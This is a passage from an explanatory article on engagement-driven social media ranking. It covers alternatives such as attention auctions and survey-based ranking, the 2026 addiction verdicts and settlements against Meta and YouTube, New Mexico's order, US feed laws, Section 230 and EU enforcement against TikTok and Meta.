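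Suppose the nurse watches gossip for ten minutes whenever she starts it, and clock repairs for four. Gossip will still bring the app more minutes than clock repairs if she accepts it more than 40% of the time.

She loses something by refusing, because gossip is better than nothing. Suppose gossip is worth 1 to her and clock repairs 3, and the app changes its recommendations after she refuses 20 clips in a row. She loses 20 units of value, then gains an extra 2 from each clip, so she needs ten more clips to make up the loss. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if she is thinking at least 30 clips ahead. Shirali proves that each type of user in his model has a threshold like this. People who don't look that far ahead end up with what suits the algorithm. Steering is also harder when many other users do want gossip, because the app needs more evidence that she is different.

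A button could help. If each press takes the nurse only 0.1 in effort, and five presses are enough to change the app's estimate of what she wants, she loses 0.5 and recovers it with the first clock repair. The small effort is useful because people who want gossip have no reason to make it. This assumes that the app uses the signal, which users of a real "not interested" button can't easily check.

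### Auctioning attention

*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) proposes replacing the ranker with an auction. Each writer has a limited budget, and software bids on their behalf for places in their followers' feeds, based on how much the writer values attention for each post. A tax reduces the budgets of writers whose posts are of low quality or little interest to readers.

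The proposal separates four interests that engagement ranking tends to conflate. Writers gain from attention they value, readers gain when a post's interest outweighs the effort of reading it, the platform gains from every view, and society gains when people see high-quality posts. The simulated readers underestimate the effort of continuing, so the platform can gain from views that make readers worse off.

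Suppose every post is worth 0.5 to a reader, and the effort of reading rises from 0 for the first post to 0.01 for the second, 0.04 for the third and so on, reaching 1 for the eleventh. A reader who judged the effort correctly would stop after eight posts, with a net gain of 2.6. A reader who felt only half the effort would read eleven and gain 1.65. A platform that maximises views does better with the second reader, who views three more posts but ends up worse off.

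In simulations on a real social network, the auctions gave writers 36% more value on average than the other feeds and distributed attention more equally. But writers who value attention highly may be propagandists. The auctions rely on the tax to discourage them, and Lee and Sundaram assume that software can already measure a post's quality and its value to readers. The other alternatives are difficult because they need the same measurements.

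### Who decides what is good

People sometimes answer surveys with what they wish they wanted. Someone may ask for documentaries and then skip every one. Ranking only by her survey answers would make her feed dull, while ignoring them would mean counting every lapse as a preference. Combining surveys with behaviour is a reasonable compromise, but the designer still has to choose how much weight each gets. Sincere answers can also have unwelcome results. In the Twitter audit, re-ranking by stated preference removed mostly tweets from the other political side.

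People can also game any new measure. Cunningham and colleagues note that some users report posts strategically, and that platforms respond by limiting how much such signals count. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because creators, who can beg for likes, can't choose which viewers are surveyed. But creators can still learn which kinds of videos get high predicted survey scores. A company can detect this by continuing to survey viewers and checking whether videos with high predicted scores start to get worse answers than expected.

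The hardest objection is that somebody at the company has to choose the survey question. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted "good for the world" as a question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Ranking by engagement also involves such judgements, since someone had to decide that a comment was worth thirty likes. But a company that claims to know what is good for people should explain to them more clearly how it decided.

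Letting people choose between feeds would spread power over ranking more widely. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps use or create their own rankers. But most people will probably keep the default feed. When Meta tested hiding like counts, 0.72% of people hid them when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

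## What courts and regulators have done about addictive design

In August 2026, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to hide like counts from users under 18 there. Later that month, Meta agreed to hide them by default from teenagers in most of the United States, which matters because few people change default settings. Neither measure restricts what anyone can post. Lawyers in these cases have mostly challenged the apps' design rather than the posts on them, because a 1996 law protects companies from lawsuits over the posts.

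### From posts to products

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of something another person posted. If a stranger posts a clip telling a damaging lie about a nurse, she can sue him but not the app that showed it to a million people. Congress passed the law after a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for its users' posts because it moderated them, which gave websites a reason not to moderate at all.

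A family whose daughter became ill after watching thousands of dieting videos can't sue the app's company over the videos, but it can argue that the company designed the app carelessly, as it might argue that a carmaker designed a car carelessly. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men had died in a car that had reached 123 miles an hour, and two of the families blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court accepted this kind of argument, reasoning that Snap could have designed a safer product without policing anyone's messages.

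This reasoning applies more easily to a speed filter than to a feed. A feed's ranker selects which posts people see, so a complaint about the ranker is hard to separate from a complaint about the posts. Autoplay and infinite scroll fall in between, because they affect how posts are delivered but work the same way whatever the posts contain.

Courts have disagreed about addictive design features. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) held that Section 230 protects most of the design features that American states had complained about, but it let the states argue that Meta failed to warn users of known risks of addiction. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* describes how plaintiffs in two state courts got further in March 2026 by arguing that the design itself caused their injuries.

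### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman also known in court as Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said recommendations, autoplay, infinite scroll and constant notifications kept her on the apps almost continuously and worsened her depression and body dysmorphia. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial in Los Angeles.

Her lawyers used internal documents to argue that Meta wanted this kind of use. One read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

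Other documents concerned engagement goals. In emails from 2014 and 2015, Mark Zuckerberg set out to raise time spent in the app by more than 10%. A later document listed milestones for Instagram, from 40 minutes of daily use per person in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to give teams goals for time spent but had changed its approach. Even without such a goal, A/B tests on engagement can keep increasing time spent.

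Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished between addiction and "problematic" use. He described K.G.M.'s 16 hours on Instagram in a single day as problematic.

After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% of each. Meta's $4.2 million share is about nine minutes of its revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. But thousands of similar cases are pending, and if 3,000 other plaintiffs won as much as K.G.M., the companies would owe them $18 billion.

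Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the jury verdict against Meta and YouTube or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed within days. The companies make their arguments in later filings. Section 230 is likely to be central, since they repeatedly objected during the trial that the questions were straying into content.

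The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and it doesn't establish how much of the harm came from autoplay, the ranker or notifications. It is still the only verdict in these individual cases. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. A second Los Angeles trial, over two other teenagers' claims, ended on 2 November 2026 when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*.

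### Average effects and one person's injury

Meta said after the verdict that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Critics of the verdict can cite experiments in which leaving a platform or changing its ranking algorithm had only small effects on wellbeing. Researchers still dispute whether heavy use counts as an addiction.

The plaintiffs can reply that a small average may hide serious harm to a few people. If an app lowered wellbeing by two standard deviations for one teenager in 50 and had no effect on the others, the average fall would be 0.04 standard deviations, the same size as the average benefit in the 2020 trial of leaving Instagram. A trivial effect on everyone could also produce that average.

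A civil jury decides whether a product more likely than not contributed substantially to one person's injury. K.G.M.'s jury could therefore accept her claim without deciding what Instagram does to teenagers in general. But no experiment can show what her adolescence would have been like without the app, and Meta's lawyers blamed difficulties at home. Test cases are also a poor guide to how common such injuries are, because the plaintiffs are not a random sample of an app's users.

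Plaintiffs also argue that companies can't rely on gaps in the science if they kept their own findings private. A filing by school districts in the federal litigation described Project Mercury, a study that Meta ran with the research firm Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing it. Meta says the method was flawed. Published deactivation experiments had similar results, so the study adds more to the case that Meta knew of a possible harm than to the evidence that a particular feature caused it.

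### New Mexico's order

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over both compulsive use and the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about safety and imposed $375 million in penalties. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury and ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a *public nuisance*, a legal term for harm to something the public shares, such as clean air.

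Judge Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads to families, schools and hospitals. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that Meta had argued that it had not interfered with any public right of this kind and that young people in the state also use other apps. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly to treat the harm, and to make changes to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 that would last five years.

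The judge did not order Meta to change its ranking algorithm, although New Mexico argued that the algorithm created harmful feedback loops. He called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. He also thought changing how Meta displays posts would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

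The state could have met the first objection, though not the second, with a narrower request, such as a ban on using predicted comments or viewing time to rank posts for teenagers. An auditor could check compliance by reading the ranker's weights.

Although Biedscheid held Meta liable for the effects of its design, he also left infinite scroll and autoplay in place. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund* quotes his view that features used across the industry need "legislative or executive branch action", because changing them at one company could damage its ability to compete.

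Meta said it would appeal. In October, a different New Mexico case ended in a far larger penalty, $25 billion, but that case concerned data privacy and hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

### The August trial and settlement

Another trial against Meta opened on 18 August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. The claims of four states served as a test for dozens of others. According to the campaign group EPIC, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages to show that it understood the risks to minors. In the trial's second week, Meta settled with nearly every state.

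So no court decided whether Meta's design had broken these states' laws. But a judge entered the agreement as a *consent judgment*, which courts can enforce. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes. This table compares some of those changes with New Mexico's order.

| | New Mexico order | Settlement |
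|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day |
| Night | No push notifications from 10pm to 7am | Apps blocked by default |
| School hours | No push notifications from 8am to 3pm | Notifications muted |
| Like counts | Hidden | Hidden by default |

These measures change the interface and limit the time available. An allowance of ninety hours a month averages three hours a day, but a teenager could use it all in nine ten-hour days. The settlement's daily limit prevents this unless a parent raises it.

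A time limit doesn't change what the ranker maximises. A teenager who uses Instagram for 50 minutes a day never reaches a two-hour limit, and the ranker can still show her whatever keeps her watching. But the limit does weaken Meta's incentive to hold its heaviest users. If a redesign makes clips 10% harder to leave, the company may gain five minutes from her but nothing from someone who is already at the limit.

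Meta agreed to pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, or roughly 0.5% of its revenue at the current rate. Scientific American reported that it will pay a further $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok match that sum and accept age checks, a night mode and a one-hour daily limit. Meta (2026) says the protections will work properly only if its competitors adopt them too. Meta would benefit commercially if they did, but the point is fair, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

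### Laws on personalised feeds

Legislatures have gone further than judges in regulating the algorithms that rank posts. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that stop platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the user's device. There are exceptions, such as for accounts the user has chosen to follow, and a chronological feed of those accounts remains legal.

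These laws restrict the data a ranker can use but not what it optimises for. An app could still show every teenager the posts with the most comments nationwide, because such a list uses no information about any individual teenager. The restriction would stop the ranker from exploiting one person's weaknesses, but posts that start arguments would still rank highly.

New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025. California's law reached the courts sooner. In December 2024 federal judge Edward Davila blocked its limits on notifications but not its rule on feeds. In September 2025 an appeals court also declined to block most of the feed rule, but it blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*,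 Davila ruled that their algorithms are not protected expression and refused to suspend enforcement while the companies appeal.

The companies argue that ranking is editorial judgement, like a newspaper's choice of what to put on its front page. The Supreme Court gave this argument considerable support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it said that selecting and arranging other people's posts under a platform's own standards is expression. It left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond solely to how users behave.

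An engagement ranker learns from users' behaviour, which makes its ranking look less like an editor's opinion, but employees choose its weights, and platforms lower the scores of posts they consider harmful or low-quality. Davila's view is a better fit for a ranker that only predicts behaviour than for one that also applies a company's standards for quality.

Companies that make the editorial argument can also lose their protection under Section 230, which covers only other people's speech. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. A federal appeals court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression, the company can be liable for them. Companies reply that Congress meant to protect choices about what to publish, and courts have not settled the point.

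All these rules depend on knowing who is a minor. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) explains that federal privacy law restricts the data companies can collect from children under 13, even to check their age. Australia's rule is based solely on age. Since December 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, but the rule does not change the feed for anyone older.

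### Europe's approach

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users' wellbeing, so regulators don't have to prove that an app injured a particular person. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum fine would be about $14.6 billion at its current rate of revenue.

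The Commission settled one case on addictive design quickly. TikTok Lite, a version of the app launched in France and Spain, let users earn points by watching and liking videos and exchange those points for rewards such as gift cards. After the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, TikTok withdrew the scheme, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring it back. The settlement ended an explicit reward for engagement but did not change the main app.

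The Commission's case about TikTok's main app began in February 2024 and reached preliminary findings two years later. The Commission said that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent in the app at night, and it found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings and has a right to respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

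The Commission opened a similar investigation into Facebook and Instagram in May 2024, but it had not issued preliminary findings on addictive design in that case when it announced its preliminary findings on TikTok.

The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to make that choice easier to find and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed. Users must still know about the option and want it.

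The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. As a consumer law, it could extend rules on addictive design to companies too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament asked for features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to be off by default for minors. Both the Parliament and the member states' governments must approve any proposal before it becomes law.

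### Could liability remove lawful speech?

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* argues that if every decision about how to present posts counts as a "design choice", Section 230 will protect almost nothing. Even a forum that puts the newest post first has made such a choice. Reason's *A jury hit Meta with a $375 million verdict* (2026) warns that the New Mexico case gives officials a new way to punish platforms for what their users say.

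Suppose an app earns $10,000 a year from a group where teenagers discuss recovering from eating disorders. Its lawyers estimate a one in 1,000 chance each year that a jury will blame the group for an injury and award $20 million. The expected cost is $20,000 a year, so the company would save money by closing the group, even if the group helps most of its members.

Critics also doubt that design and content can be separated, since an endless feed holds people's attention only if its content interests them. Plaintiffs can answer that design affects behaviour even when the content stays the same. The Netflix experiment supports this answer, since people watched less without autoplay even though the same films and programmes were available.

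A company that fears such lawsuits could therefore turn off autoplay for teenagers without removing a single post. It could also keep autoplay and remove all posts on subjects that might come up in court. If autoplay lengthens millions of visits and only a few thousand people would miss the posts, removing the posts is cheaper. A law that restricts autoplay itself wouldn't let the company keep the feature and remove posts instead.
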